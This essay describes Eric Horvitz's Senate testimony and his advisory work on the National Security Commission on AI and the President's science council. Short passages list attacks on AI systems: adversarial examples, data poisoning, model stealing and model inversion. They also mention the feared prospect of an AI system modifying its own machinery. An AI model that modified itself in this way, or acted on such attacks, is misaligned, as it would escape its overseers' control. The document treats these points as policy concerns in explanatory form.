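# Eric Horvitz's testimony to Congress and his federal advisory work on AI

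## Who Eric Horvitz is and how he came to advise the US government

Eric Horvitz is a computer scientist and physician who joined Microsoft as a researcher in 1993 and has been its chief scientific officer since March 2020. He has also advised the US government on artificial intelligence. He testified to Senate subcommittees in November 2016 and May 2022. In 2018 he joined the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the Commission), a temporary 15-member body that Congress created that year and that reported in March 2021. From September 2021 he sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (the Council), the group of outside experts who advised President Biden. How closely the resulting documents reflect Horvitz's own views depends on how each body works.

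Horvitz earned both an M.D. and a Ph.D. at Stanford University. According to Microsoft's profile of him, his research concerns perception, reasoning and decision-making under uncertainty. A program designed for such decisions can act without a certain answer by estimating how probable each outcome is, putting a value on each, and picking the action with the best expected result. In his written statement to the Senate, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), he gave a medical example on which he had co-written a study two years earlier. Many patients return to the hospital soon after discharge. A model trained on hospital records can identify those at high risk, and the hospital can then focus its readmission-prevention programs on them.

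Horvitz has also worked on bounded rationality, or how to make good decisions with limited time and computing power. He has studied when software should interrupt people, which means weighing how useful the information is against how much the interruption would disrupt their concentration. According to GeekWire, his research led to a feature of Cortana, Microsoft's digital assistant, that finds commitments people make in email and reminds them of those commitments.

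Horvitz's policy work began in his professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). As its president, he brought together AI researchers and scholars of cognitive science, philosophy and law in 2008 and 2009 to consider where the field was heading. They worked in subgroups on near-term developments, long-term possibilities, and legal and ethical concerns, then met for three days at Asilomar in California and issued a short report. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) traces its origin to that meeting and to the advances in AI that followed.

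The One Hundred Year Study started at Stanford in the fall of 2014. Every five years, a new panel is to assess the state of AI and its effects on society. Microsoft credits Horvitz with establishing the study, but he did not write its first report. He was one of seven members of a Standing Committee that set the panel's subject and recruited its chair, Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin. In September 2016, Stone's panel of 17 found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. That was the panel's finding, so it can't be taken as Horvitz's opinion. The panel also urged government to build up its technical expertise in AI. It left out military uses because it had chosen to study life in a North American city. Two years later, Congress wanted advice on military uses of AI.

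The same month, Microsoft formed the Partnership on AI with Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Google's DeepMind. MESA's *Microsoft Continues Aggressive AI Push with Creation of New Business Group* dates the announcement to September 28, 2016. Horvitz was a founding co-chair and later chaired the board alone. On the Partnership on AI's *Eric Horvitz, Chair* page, he described its purpose as for industry and specialists in ethics, law and policy to work together on best practices and on topics such as privacy, bias and safety. All the founders were companies developing AI, so the post probably gave him standing as a representative of the industry more than as an outside critic.

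Horvitz had already given talks in June 2016 at two meetings on AI that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held with outside partners. One was on AI and social good, and the other, held with Carnegie Mellon University, was on safety and control.

### Posts at Microsoft and roles in Washington

When Horvitz testified in 2016, he ran just one lab, Microsoft's research lab in Redmond, Washington. DeepAI's *Eric Horvitz*, an aggregator's profile and so a weak source, dates his first post as a director to 2013. Two months before the hearing, Microsoft had combined its research organization with more than 5,000 product engineers and scientists in a new AI and Research Group and put Harry Shum in charge (Microsoft, 2016).

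Horvitz was promoted in early May 2017, when Jeannette Wing left Microsoft Research for Columbia University. Wright (2017), in *Eric Horvitz, Former CCC Council Member, is New Head of Research*, called him the new head of Microsoft Research. GeekWire reported more precisely that he became director of Microsoft Research Labs, responsible for the labs outside Asia, while Shum still oversaw all of the company's research.

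Two months later, on July 12, Microsoft (2017) first publicly discussed Microsoft Research AI, a hub inside its research organization that would reunite separate branches of AI, such as machine learning, perception and language processing. The announcement did not name a head, but Research Live (2017) reported that Horvitz led the hub and that it involved more than 100 scientists. Horvitz, as director of the labs, explained the group's aims in a Bloomberg story that TechCentral carried. Also on July 12, Microsoft announced Aether, an internal advisory panel on AI ethics, with Horvitz as chair and direct access to the chief executive, Satya Nadella.

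In March 2020 Horvitz took the new company-wide post of chief scientific officer, and Peter Lee took over the labs. *Former Microsoft Research Director Becomes Its First Chief Scientific Officer* (Bekker, 2020) and GeekWire reported the change.

| Date | At Microsoft | In Washington |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Director of the Redmond lab | Speaks at two White House meetings on AI |
| November 30, 2016 | Director of the Redmond lab | Testifies at the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" hearing |
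| May 2017 | Becomes director of Microsoft Research Labs | |
| July 2017 | Microsoft Research AI starts under him | |
| November 14, 2018 | Director of Microsoft Research Labs | Joins the Commission |
| March 2020 | Becomes chief scientific officer | On the Commission |
| March 2021 | Chief scientific officer | The Commission issues its final report |
| September 22, 2021 | Chief scientific officer | Biden names him to the Council |
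| May 3, 2022 | Chief scientific officer | Testifies to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee |
| January 23, 2025 | Chief scientific officer | President Trump revokes the order behind Biden's Council |

Horvitz's federal roles overlapped only partly with his leadership of Microsoft Research AI. He spoke to the Senate in 2016, more than seven months before Microsoft announced that group. He was still director of the labs when he joined the Commission, and presumably gave up Microsoft Research AI no later than March 2020, when Lee took over. The Commission's final report, the 2022 testimony and the Council's work all came after that. *Commissioner Bios*, an appendix to the final report, lists him as chief scientific officer. The White House's *President Biden Announces Members of President's Council of Advisors* (2021) does too, and adds that he "previously led Microsoft Research."

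### Hearings, the Commission and the Council

A witness at a Senate hearing must be invited by the committee or subcommittee holding it. Palmer (2007), in *Senate Committee Hearings*, adds that committees think carefully about which viewpoints they want to hear. A rule described in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) lets the minority call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, except in the Appropriations Committee.

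Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, convened the 2016 hearing as chairman of the Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness. He thought it was Congress's first hearing on AI, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) lists five witnesses, including Horvitz. Two of the others, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, later served with him on the Commission.

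The committee's notice listed Horvitz first as interim co-chair of the Partnership on AI and second as a Microsoft manager. He mentioned the Partnership in his opening lines but then told the senators, "I am speaking today in my role at Microsoft." His written statement therefore shows what he and Microsoft were prepared to tell Congress together, and his own views are hard to separate from the company's. He offered "my thoughts" on the challenges of AI but introduced the policy advice with "We recommend."

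Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) presented the Commission's final recommendations to two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony*, "on behalf of the full group of commissioners." Horvitz was not one of the four signatories, so the testimony is a source for the Commission's position rather than his own.

Congress created the Commission through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which Donald Trump signed on August 13, 2018. Lawmakers told it to review advances in AI, considering American competitiveness, national security and ethics. They gave it a budget of up to $10 million, according to FedScoop's *Alphabet, Microsoft leaders named to National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Leaders from both parties on six congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the secretary of defense chose two, and the secretary of commerce chose one.

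Representative Adam Smith, a Democrat from Washington State, appointed Horvitz to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, as the Commission's list of members confirms. Smith was then the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the House Armed Services Committee. On the same day, the committee's Republican chairman, Mac Thornberry, appointed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who went on to chair the Commission. C4ISRNET's *House leaders appoint new members to AI commission* (2018) reported both appointments. The full membership became public in January 2019, and the Commission began work that spring.

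The act placed the Commission "in the executive branch." Trump (2018), in *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, objected that under the separation of powers, a body with 12 members chosen by legislators could not belong there. He still welcomed the Commission and said his administration would treat it as an independent entity.

Biden set up the Council in his first week in office through the White House's *Executive Order on President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2021). The president's science advisor has a seat and co-chairs the meetings. The president appoints the other members from outside the federal government, and they are unpaid apart from travel expenses. Biden capped the membership at 26, then raised the limit to 32 in the White House's *Executive Order on Amending Executive Order 14007* (2021), nine days before he named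 Horvitz and 29 others. Several other members also came from technology companies, including the chief scientist of NVIDIA, the chief executive of AMD and the head of information security at Google Cloud. A president can also end the Council. Trump revoked Biden's order three days into his second term and established a new body under the same name in the White House's *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025).

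Neither the Commission nor the Council could require anyone to follow its recommendations. Under the federal law on advisory committees, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024), such bodies are "advisory only." Section 1008 leaves every decision about their recommendations to the president or a federal officer, unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. The law also requires the president or a delegate to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction within a year of a public report from a committee that advises the president.

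The reports of such bodies are harder to use as evidence about one member than testimony is. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote in the preface to its *Final Report* that its 15 members reached consensus. The report therefore shows what 15 people with different employers and political sponsors were willing to accept, but not who proposed a passage, who wanted it stronger or who gave way on it.

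Horvitz's roles in working groups help identify his own contributions. The Commission divided its work among groups of commissioners called "lines of effort," and according to Microsoft's profile, Horvitz chaired the one on ethical and trustworthy AI. That group produced the Commission's *Key Considerations*, a set of recommended practices for responsible AI, which Horvitz includes in *AI, Responsibility, and Society*, a list of his own work. But he also includes the whole final report, so the list shows what he took part in rather than what he wrote. Biden's order likewise allowed the Council to form subcommittees and ad hoc groups, which prepared material for the full membership. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Eric Horvitz, MD, PhD*, he co-led Council studies in healthcare and the biosciences, which is stronger evidence of his contribution than his being one of 30 members.

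Meeting records are the other way to trace a member's position. Advisory committees must keep detailed minutes and make them public, as *The Federal Advisory Committee System* (2011) explains, and the Commission also streamed about 15 hours of deliberations over five plenary sessions. By law, the minutes must accurately describe "matters discussed and conclusions reached," but they do not have to record who argued for what. Votes are more useful where the minutes include them. An abstention, where a member votes neither for nor against, at least identifies a recommendation that the member did not formally endorse, whether because of a conflict of interest or for another reason.

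## What Horvitz told Congress in 2016 and 2022, and what he has said since

Senator Ted Cruz opened the November 2016 hearing by comparing AI to the assembly line and the internet. He warned that the United States could lose its lead to China or Russia, according to his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. The Computing Research Association lists four of the five invited witnesses as having appeared: Horvitz, Andrew Moore, Steve Chien and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Its list omits Andrew Futreal, a professor of genomic medicine.

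All four wanted the government to spend more on AI research, according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness*. Moore worried most about a shortage of trained people and wanted to prepare a million high school students to work in AI. Chien pointed out that companies have no clear financial motive to explore the solar system. Brockman wanted public contests and better measurements, so that officials could tell progress from hype. Horvitz wanted systems that complement people's abilities and can explain their recommendations.

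### Turning predictions into decisions

Much of Horvitz's written statement was about uses of AI that he thought were already within reach. He described a pipeline from "data to predictions to decisions," and hospital readmissions were one of his main examples. He cited a 2009 study of Medicare patients hospitalized in 2004. About 20% of them were readmitted within 30 days and 35% within 90 days, at an estimated cost of $17.4 billion that year.

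Given a model's estimates, the hospital still has to decide how high a risk justifies extra help. A prevention program pays for itself when

*p × e × C > k*

where *p* is the patient's chance of readmission, *e* is the share of readmissions that the program prevents, *C* is the cost of one readmission and *k* is the cost of the program per patient.

The numbers in this illustration are made up, except for the 20% readmission rate. Suppose a readmission costs $10,000, and the program costs $500 per patient and prevents a quarter of readmissions. The program then breaks even for a patient with a 20% risk. Suppose also that 200 of 1,000 patients would be readmitted without the program, and that a model can identify a group of 200 patients with a 50% risk.

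| Who gets the program | Cost | Readmissions prevented | Savings | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 patients | $500,000 | 50 | $500,000 | $0 |
| The 200 at highest risk | $100,000 | 25 | $250,000 | $150,000 gain |
| The other 800 | $400,000 | 25 | $250,000 | $150,000 loss |

The hospital gains $150,000 by enrolling only the high-risk group and nothing by enrolling everyone. The program is the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from predicting who is at high risk.

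This assumes that the program works equally well for everyone, which may be wrong. The sickest patients might return whatever the hospital does. A model that predicts who will return doesn't necessarily predict who will benefit from the program, because that depends on what effect the program has on each patient. In the same statement, Horvitz listed the discovery of causes as an open research problem and noted that most machine learning had focused on associations.

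He made a similar case for cars. Researchers had estimated that warning and automatic braking systems could cut serious injuries from rear-end collisions by nearly half. These systems also have to turn a prediction into a decision, and Horvitz wanted them to miss few dangers and raise few false alarms.

### Safety and values in the 2016 statement

Horvitz expected AI to spread into work where mistakes are dangerous, including surgery, air transport and weapons. He described four kinds of concern:

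- A system may take costly actions that nobody intended.
- An attacker may cause harmful behavior by interfering with one of its components.
- A system may run into trouble because of something it never considered. Horvitz explained in a footnote that a system built in a laboratory can meet situations in the open world that its designers left out of its model.
- A system might modify itself, changing its own operating parameters and machinery. Horvitz reported this as a fear that others had expressed, and did not say how likely he thought it was.

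For the first concern, he cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a technical paper on AI accidents by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Brockman, another of the four witnesses at this first hearing, also cited the paper and called it a roadmap for safety research. His organization, OpenAI, had worked on it with researchers from Google, Stanford and Berkeley.

Horvitz then turned to remedies. One was verification, in which engineers prove that a program will stay within set limits, either by analyzing it beforehand or by monitoring it as it runs. Another came from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats. Engineers can combine a model of how a machine behaves with a model of its sensors' errors, then design a controller that keeps the probability of unsafe behavior within a small limit they have chosen.

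That kind of guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. Suppose engineers show that a car will fail less than once in a million trips, given a certain amount of sensor error. If fog makes the sensors much less accurate than that, the figure no longer applies. The method is therefore weakest against Horvitz's third concern, situations missing from the model. He acknowledged that the guarantees depended on assumptions, and he also wanted failsafe designs and research on systems that respond sensibly to "unknown unknowns."

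His last group of remedies dealt with control shared between people and machines. Someone who takes over from an automated system needs to know what it has been doing and where the task stands. Horvitz wanted systems to take account of a person's attention, explain their conclusions and make sure the person understands the situation, especially at handover.

In a separate discussion of values, Horvitz noted that an automated car may have to choose between endangering its passengers and endangering pedestrians. He wrote that as such systems gain autonomy, the values behind their decisions should be "aligned with the values of people and with greater society." This is an early statement of the alignment problem to Congress, but it leaves out the hard political question of who should decide when passengers and pedestrians want different things from the car.

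### What he recommended, and what the senators asked

The statement ended with six recommendations:

1. Fund public research on the principles, applications and tools of AI.
2. Fund research that combines AI with law, policy, psychology, economics and ethics, to understand and monitor its effects on society.
3. Give citizens and researchers easier access to government datasets, with regard for privacy and security.
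4. Bring governments, industry and civil society together to develop ethical guidelines and best practices, and perhaps later more formal industry standards.
5. Protect privacy without limiting innovation, for example by encouraging ways to analyze data without revealing identities.
6. Pay for or encourage training in science and technology, including retraining for people already at work.

None of these would create an AI regulator or a licensing system. The fourth and fifth come closest to rules for companies, but Horvitz made both conditional on not holding back innovation. This approach suited Microsoft, which would also have gained from public research, open data and a larger supply of trained workers. But Brockman did not ask for a regulator either, and OpenAI was then a nonprofit.

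Brockman went further than Horvitz on safety in one respect, by making coordination between government and industry on "safety, security, and ethics" one of his three main points. Horvitz described the technical dangers in more detail, but none of his six recommendations was specifically about safety research, so a senator who read only the last two pages could easily have missed his concern.

Cruz mentioned Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films, and asked whether Elon Musk was right to fear that building AI meant "summoning the demon." Musk was then co-chair of OpenAI, whose chief technology officer was on the panel. According to the Computing Research Association, the witnesses agreed that AI posed no imminent threat but that it was time to start thinking about the dangers. Moore called current systems "idiot savants," and Horvitz said that imagining bad outcomes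 in detail helps people prevent them.

The Register reported that Horvitz also complained of hype about general AI, systems that can handle many kinds of tasks. Brockman thought such systems could be ten to a hundred years away. Horvitz's position was consistent with his written statement, in which he took long-term risks seriously as a research subject but did not predict a disaster.

The Register's account gives more weight to nearer-term problems. If an intelligent system makes a mistake, the programmer, the user or the maker of the software might be to blame. "Things are unsettled in this space," Horvitz said of liability, and he didn't propose a rule. On bias, he told the senators that high-stakes applications should not carry cultural biases. His written statement had given the example of models that help judges decide on bail. If past data reflect unfair treatment, such a model can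 learn it and make it worse.

### AI and cybersecurity in 2022

Horvitz testified a second time on May 3, 2022, before the Senate Armed Services Committee's Cybersecurity Subcommittee, chaired by Senator Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat. Moore testified again, now for Google Cloud, alongside Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The subject was much narrower than in 2016, and the advice was more specific.

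Horvitz's written statement, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2022), began with defense. Traditional security software can look for an exact copy of a known malicious file, but an attacker can get past it by changing the file slightly. Machine learning can find features that a new file shares with older ones. Microsoft's security software had combined machine learning with "fuzzy hashing," which produces similar fingerprints for similar files, to block a new variant of malware used by a Russian intelligence group. In March 2022, the company's software also blocked data-erasing malware at a Ukrainian shipping company on first encounter.

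AI can also sort security alerts. Horvitz cited a survey in which 51% of security team managers said the number of alerts overwhelmed their staff, who spent 27% of their time on false alarms. In the hearing, he suggested that how readily an automated system acts should depend on the situation. A hospital and an office might both disconnect a computer that looks infected, but the harm from a mistaken disconnection would differ. His readmissions example involved the same weighing of probabilities and consequences.

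These examples show that the methods worked in particular cases, but not how often attacks got through. Most of the examples came from Microsoft, which sells the products. Its commercial interest was plainer in the discussion that followed. Asked what Microsoft had learned from the Hafnium hacking campaign, Horvitz said the main lesson was that a company's own machines were less secure than the cloud, and he recommended moving to the cloud. Moore, whose employer also sells cloud services, gave similar advice. The advice may be good, particularly for small businesses without technical staff, but both men's employers stood to gain from it.

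#### The forecast about attackers

Horvitz said there was "scarce information to date on the active use of AI in cyberattacks," and he based his forecast of such attacks mainly on demonstrations by researchers. In one 2021 study, phishing emails written by a language model fooled more people than emails written by humans. He expected sophisticated attackers to adopt AI first, and others to follow as tools were shared and sold.

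Manchin explained why this would matter. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers had compromised thousands of networks but could exploit only some of them, because people had to do the work by hand. AI could remove that limit. Lohn was less sure that AI had made much difference so far. He said attackers had already automated so much with ordinary software that they had little need for AI.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona then asked how far away the country was from AI that could write powerful attack code from a simple set of requirements. Horvitz gave no date. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022), he pointed to Copilot, Microsoft's AI coding assistant, which was then available only to selected users. He said automated code-writing systems were "surprisingly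 real these days" and that Microsoft had studied how to make Copilot safer before its general release.

By 2026 Kelly's question had become a practical one. In April, Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

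This supports Horvitz's forecast of what AI would become able to do. It is weaker evidence about what attackers have done with it, which was the other half of his forecast. His prediction that AI would make attacks more successful and widespread was also hard to get wrong, because he didn't say when or by how much. Lohn warned more specifically that if AI finds flaws faster than organizations install the fixes, the world could become less safe even when the fixes exist.

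#### Attacks on AI itself

AI systems also give attackers something new to attack. Horvitz described four methods:

- **Adversarial examples** are inputs altered to fool a system. Researchers had changed an image of a stop sign so that an AI system read it as a yield sign, although people could see no difference.
- **Data poisoning** means adding false or biased examples to the data from which a system learns. Horvitz had already mentioned this danger in 2016.
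- **Model stealing** means working out the details of someone else's model.
- **Model inversion** means reconstructing the private data on which developers trained a model.

Ordinary software flaws also matter. One popular platform for building neural networks had 201 known vulnerabilities in 2021. Horvitz thought organizations were paying too little attention, and cited a Microsoft survey of 28 of them. He also quoted the Commission's finding that attacks of this kind were already happening. That finding came from one of two chapters that he said had grown out of the work he chaired.

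His recommendations to the Pentagon and other agencies included more research, more training and better checks on the data and software they use to build AI. He also wanted the government to require security reviews of its own AI projects. This requirement was firmer than anything on his 2016 list, though it would bind federal agencies, not companies in general.

Horvitz also discussed fabricated video and audio. He thought that in the long run neither people nor AI would be able to tell fakes from real recordings reliably, so he wanted cameras and editing software to attach a cryptographic record of where a recording came from and how it had been changed. He urged Congress to pass the Deepfake Task Force Act and agencies to adopt the technology. Microsoft had helped develop it, so Horvitz was an advocate for the technology as well as an expert on it. Such a record can show that a video is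 genuine, but a video without one may be fake or just old.

Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota asked the witnesses to grade the Defense Department's use of AI. Horvitz replied, "I would give most of this country a D, maybe a C minus," comparing its performance with what AI made possible. He then praised the department's efforts to catch up. Lohn said he would not give a grade as low as a D.

### Regulation, research money and understanding since 2025

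In June 2025 Horvitz spoke about regulation at a meeting of the AAAI, the professional society he had once led. The Trump administration was then proposing to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Guardian first reported that Horvitz had said this plan would "hold us back." On June 24 the newspaper withdrew that claim and changed its headline to *Regulation 'done properly' can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist*.

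In the corrected version, "hold us back" is what opponents of regulation say about it, and Horvitz was telling scientists to answer them. He argued that guidance, regulation and controls could make the field advance faster, and that regulation "can speed us up done properly." He did not say which regulations he wanted, or whether states or the federal government should make them.

The difference matters because Microsoft was lobbying for the ban along with Google, Meta and Amazon, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Guardian. Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, said the company wanted to avoid 50 conflicting state approaches. He favored federal rules for the safety and security of the most advanced models, with some room left for the states. The Guardian still saw an apparent contradiction between Horvitz and his employer. But someone can believe that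 regulation helps and also want it to come from the federal government, so Horvitz's remarks are poor evidence that he disagreed with Microsoft about the ban.

Horvitz was more direct about research funding, criticizing the administration's cuts to university research in a 2026 interview with the Financial Times. BitcoinEthereumNews' *$1 billion in cuts*, a weak, secondhand source, quotes him as saying that he personally found it hard to see the logic of competing with other countries while making the cuts. Telecomlive's *Microsoft chief scientist Eric Horvitz is among rare senior executives* includes the same remark. The administration had canceled more than 1,600 National Science Foundation grants worth nearly $1 billion, and officials defended the cuts as a way to save money or end diversity programs.

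Horvitz argued that without government support the country would be "decades away" from the AI it now has. One of his examples was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed it with the help of public grants, and leading AI companies now use it to train their models. This shows that public money mattered in the past, but not how much harm the present cuts will do, since companies now do far more AI research themselves. But Horvitz was already worried about academic researchers in 2022, when he told senators that only about two places in the United States had enough computing power to build the largest models.

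This is perhaps the easiest of his public policy statements to attribute to Horvitz himself. He also supported public research in 2016, but as a Microsoft witness. This time he spoke in the first person and criticized a president with whom large technology companies, including Microsoft, had mostly tried to stay on good terms.

His other statements in 2026 were broader. At Stanford in February, he said that people would not fully understand AI's effects on society for decades, according to *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (The Stanford Daily, 2026). In June, *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported his warning of a "narrowing window to understand AI." The worry was that AI might soon understand people far better than people understand AI. Ten years earlier, Horvitz had wanted systems to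 explain their recommendations so that users could trust them.

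## The National Security Commission on AI and Horvitz's part in its report

Horvitz's clearest contribution to the Commission was its guidance on responsible AI. In May 2019 the commissioners agreed to form four working groups and three special projects, one of them on the responsible use of AI, according to meeting records the Commission later released (NSCAI, 2020). Horvitz chaired the line of effort on ethics and responsible AI. Its other members were Jason Matheny, who directed a technology policy center at Georgetown University; Mignon Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission; and José-Marie Griffiths, the president of Dakota State University. Horvitz was the only one of the four who worked for a large technology company.

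### The Key Considerations

The Commission published a first version of the group's Key Considerations in July 2020 and attached a shortened one to its final report. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) published the full text under their own names that April, as *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*. Horvitz was the only commissioner among the four authors. The footnotes cite his study of hospital readmissions, his June 2016 talk on AI safety and a 2015 article he wrote with the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. Of the documents that came out of the Commission, this one best shows Horvitz's own thinking.

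By 2020 the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had adopted ethical principles for AI. But an engineer can't tell what to build from a principle such as fairness. The Key Considerations, which have five parts, were meant to provide guidance on that.

The first part covers values and the law, using military personnel decisions as its example. The Pentagon was working on a system to identify service members whose health might soon make them unfit to serve, so that they could get early treatment or enter the disability process. The first part compares this to a civilian system for selecting patients for extra care, which had put Black patients at a substantial disadvantage. It also warns that software for evaluations and promotions could reinforce existing biases.

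As with hospital readmissions, someone has to choose how high a person's estimated risk must be before the system flags them. In this made-up example, 100 of 1,000 service members will become unfit to serve.

| Threshold | People flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 250 | 90 | 160 | 10 |
| High | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The low threshold finds 30 more of the people at risk but causes 140 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if missing one person does more than about 4.7 times (140 ÷ 30) as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true if a flag leads to a medical appointment, but it is less likely if a flag can end a career. Statistics alone can't determine which threshold is better, so Horvitz and colleagues recommended that agencies document the threshold and the reasons for it, and have experts review them.

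The same difficulty comes up when a system pursues several goals at once. An automated vehicle can trade safety for speed, and whoever sets the weight on each is making a value judgment. Horvitz and his co-authors also wanted agencies to rule out some outcomes altogether, whatever the weights. Horvitz's 2016 statement had left open who should choose between competing values. Here he and his co-authors acknowledged that "someone or some organization" has to decide. They asked developers to define fairness together with the people who have a stake in the system, though people may still disagree about the result.

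The second part covers engineering. Attackers cause some failures, using the methods Horvitz later described to the Senate in 2022. Others are accidents. A system may score well on its stated goal while defeating that goal's purpose, or two systems that passed their tests separately may behave unexpectedly when they interact, perhaps because one belongs to an adversary. One recommended practice is red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail or break its rules.

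The other three parts cover system performance, teamwork between people and AI, and accountability. On performance, the paper notes that a test result is a statistic over many cases and can change with the setting, so it recommends that developers specify when a system needs retesting. On teamwork, it recommends that military systems give operators cues to help them tell active fighters from civilians and from people who have surrendered. On accountability, it recommends logs and audits that let investigators reconstruct what a system did and who was using it.

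The short version of NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) recommended that the heads of national security agencies adopt these practices. These agencies included the Pentagon, the FBI and the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy, State, and Health and Human Services. The same standards were to apply to systems that agencies bought, which would include Microsoft's. The recommendations were not binding, because the Commission wanted agencies to keep the flexibility to write their own policies.

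The Key Considerations contributed to two chapters of the final report. Chapter 7 is about justified confidence, the Commission's term for trust based on evidence such as testing and monitoring. *The Final Report* lists the chapter's subjects as reliable AI, human-AI teaming, testing, leadership and accountability, which are close to the last four parts of the Key Considerations. Chapter 8, on privacy, civil liberties and civil rights, covers the first part. Horvitz and his co-authors wrote that their concepts were "instrumental" in developing both chapters. This is a claim about their own work, but the overlap in subject matter supports it.

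### The final report's strategy

The other 14 chapters are mostly about competition, and Horvitz's part in them is much harder to trace. The Commission argued that the government was "not prepared to defend the United States in the coming AI era" and that China could overtake it. Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wrote in NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* that the government was "a long way from being 'AI-ready.'" They said the business leaders on the Commission were the most frustrated by the government's slow progress, because they knew that large institutions could adopt AI.

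The Commission's remedy was more money, more skilled people and stronger leadership. Its main proposals were these:

- The Defense Department should have the foundations for widespread use of AI in place by 2025.
- Federal spending on non-defense AI research should double repeatedly until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026.
- A new Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House should set strategy. In the draft that Defense Daily's *AI Commission Begins Deliberating Final Report, Keeps Recommendation For White House Leadership* described, the vice president would chair it.
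- A digital service academy, an accredited university, should train technical staff for the government.
- The United States should stay at least two generations ahead of its rivals in making computer chips, with the help of a large tax credit for manufacturers.
- Every foreigner who earned an AI doctorate at an accredited American university should get a green card.

The Commission opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. According to VentureBeat, it called a ban "not currently in the interest of U.S. or international security" and expected China and Russia to ignore one. It favored standards instead, and thought the weapons could have military and even humanitarian benefits. But it wanted the United States to commit to never automating the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

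### What became of the recommendations

The Commission sent Congress recommendations while it was still working on its final report, along with draft legislation that lawmakers could copy. By its own count, 19 of its recommendations were in the defense act that Congress passed in December 2020, three months before the report came out. A reposted copy of WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021) gives two examples. One provision directed the Pentagon to bring in AI specialists from technology companies through an existing exchange program. Another had the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's AI office, report directly to the deputy secretary of defense.

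Congress acted more slowly on the safeguards. In November 2021 it was still considering whether to require a senior official for responsible AI in each national security agency and military service. It was also considering formal assessments of the risks to privacy and civil liberties from AI systems that involve people in the United States. These proposals were the closest to the work of Horvitz's group.

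The research budget was the most ambitious target. Doubling it every year to reach $32 billion in 2026 meant spending $2 billion in 2022, $4 billion in 2023, $8 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in 2025, so more than half of the increase would have come in the last year. In May 2024, three years after the Commission's report, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, from a bipartisan group of senators called the AI Working Group, still described $32 billion as a level to reach "as soon as possible." The Trump administration later cut research funding, which Horvitz criticized, though the canceled grants were not specifically for AI.

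Congress did more for chipmakers in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip factories. Biden had already backed federal support for the industry when the Commission reported, so the Commission deserves little credit for the law.

Whether the Pentagon met its 2025 goal depends on what counts as a foundation for widespread use of AI. In May 2022, Horvitz gave the country a low grade for its use of AI, but that was too early to show whether the Pentagon would meet the goal.

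### Company seats and abstentions

The Commission included executives from four companies that sold cloud computing and competed for Pentagon contracts: Safra Catz of Oracle, Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Google and Andy Jassy of Amazon. Schmidt had been on the board of Google's parent company until 2019 and had since invested in Rebellion Defense, a military contractor. Three of the four witnesses at the 2016 Senate hearing were also commissioners.

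Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, called the Commission "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body." She had helped organize protests at Google against the company's work on military drone footage. She objected that people from the industry were writing policy that could bring it hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of the Commission's advice fit that description, such as its recommendation that the Pentagon build a platform for AI projects using services from "a pool of vetted cloud companies."

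Ylli Bajraktari, the Commission's executive director, replied that most of the 15 members did not come from the technology industry and that lawmakers and government agencies had appointed them. He also said the Commission had consulted hundreds of companies and academics, as well as allies. The four company executives could not outvote the other 11 members, but a commission that works by consensus has to find wording that all its members can accept, including the executives. Consultation doesn't remove a conflict of interest either, since the commissioners still decided which advice to take.

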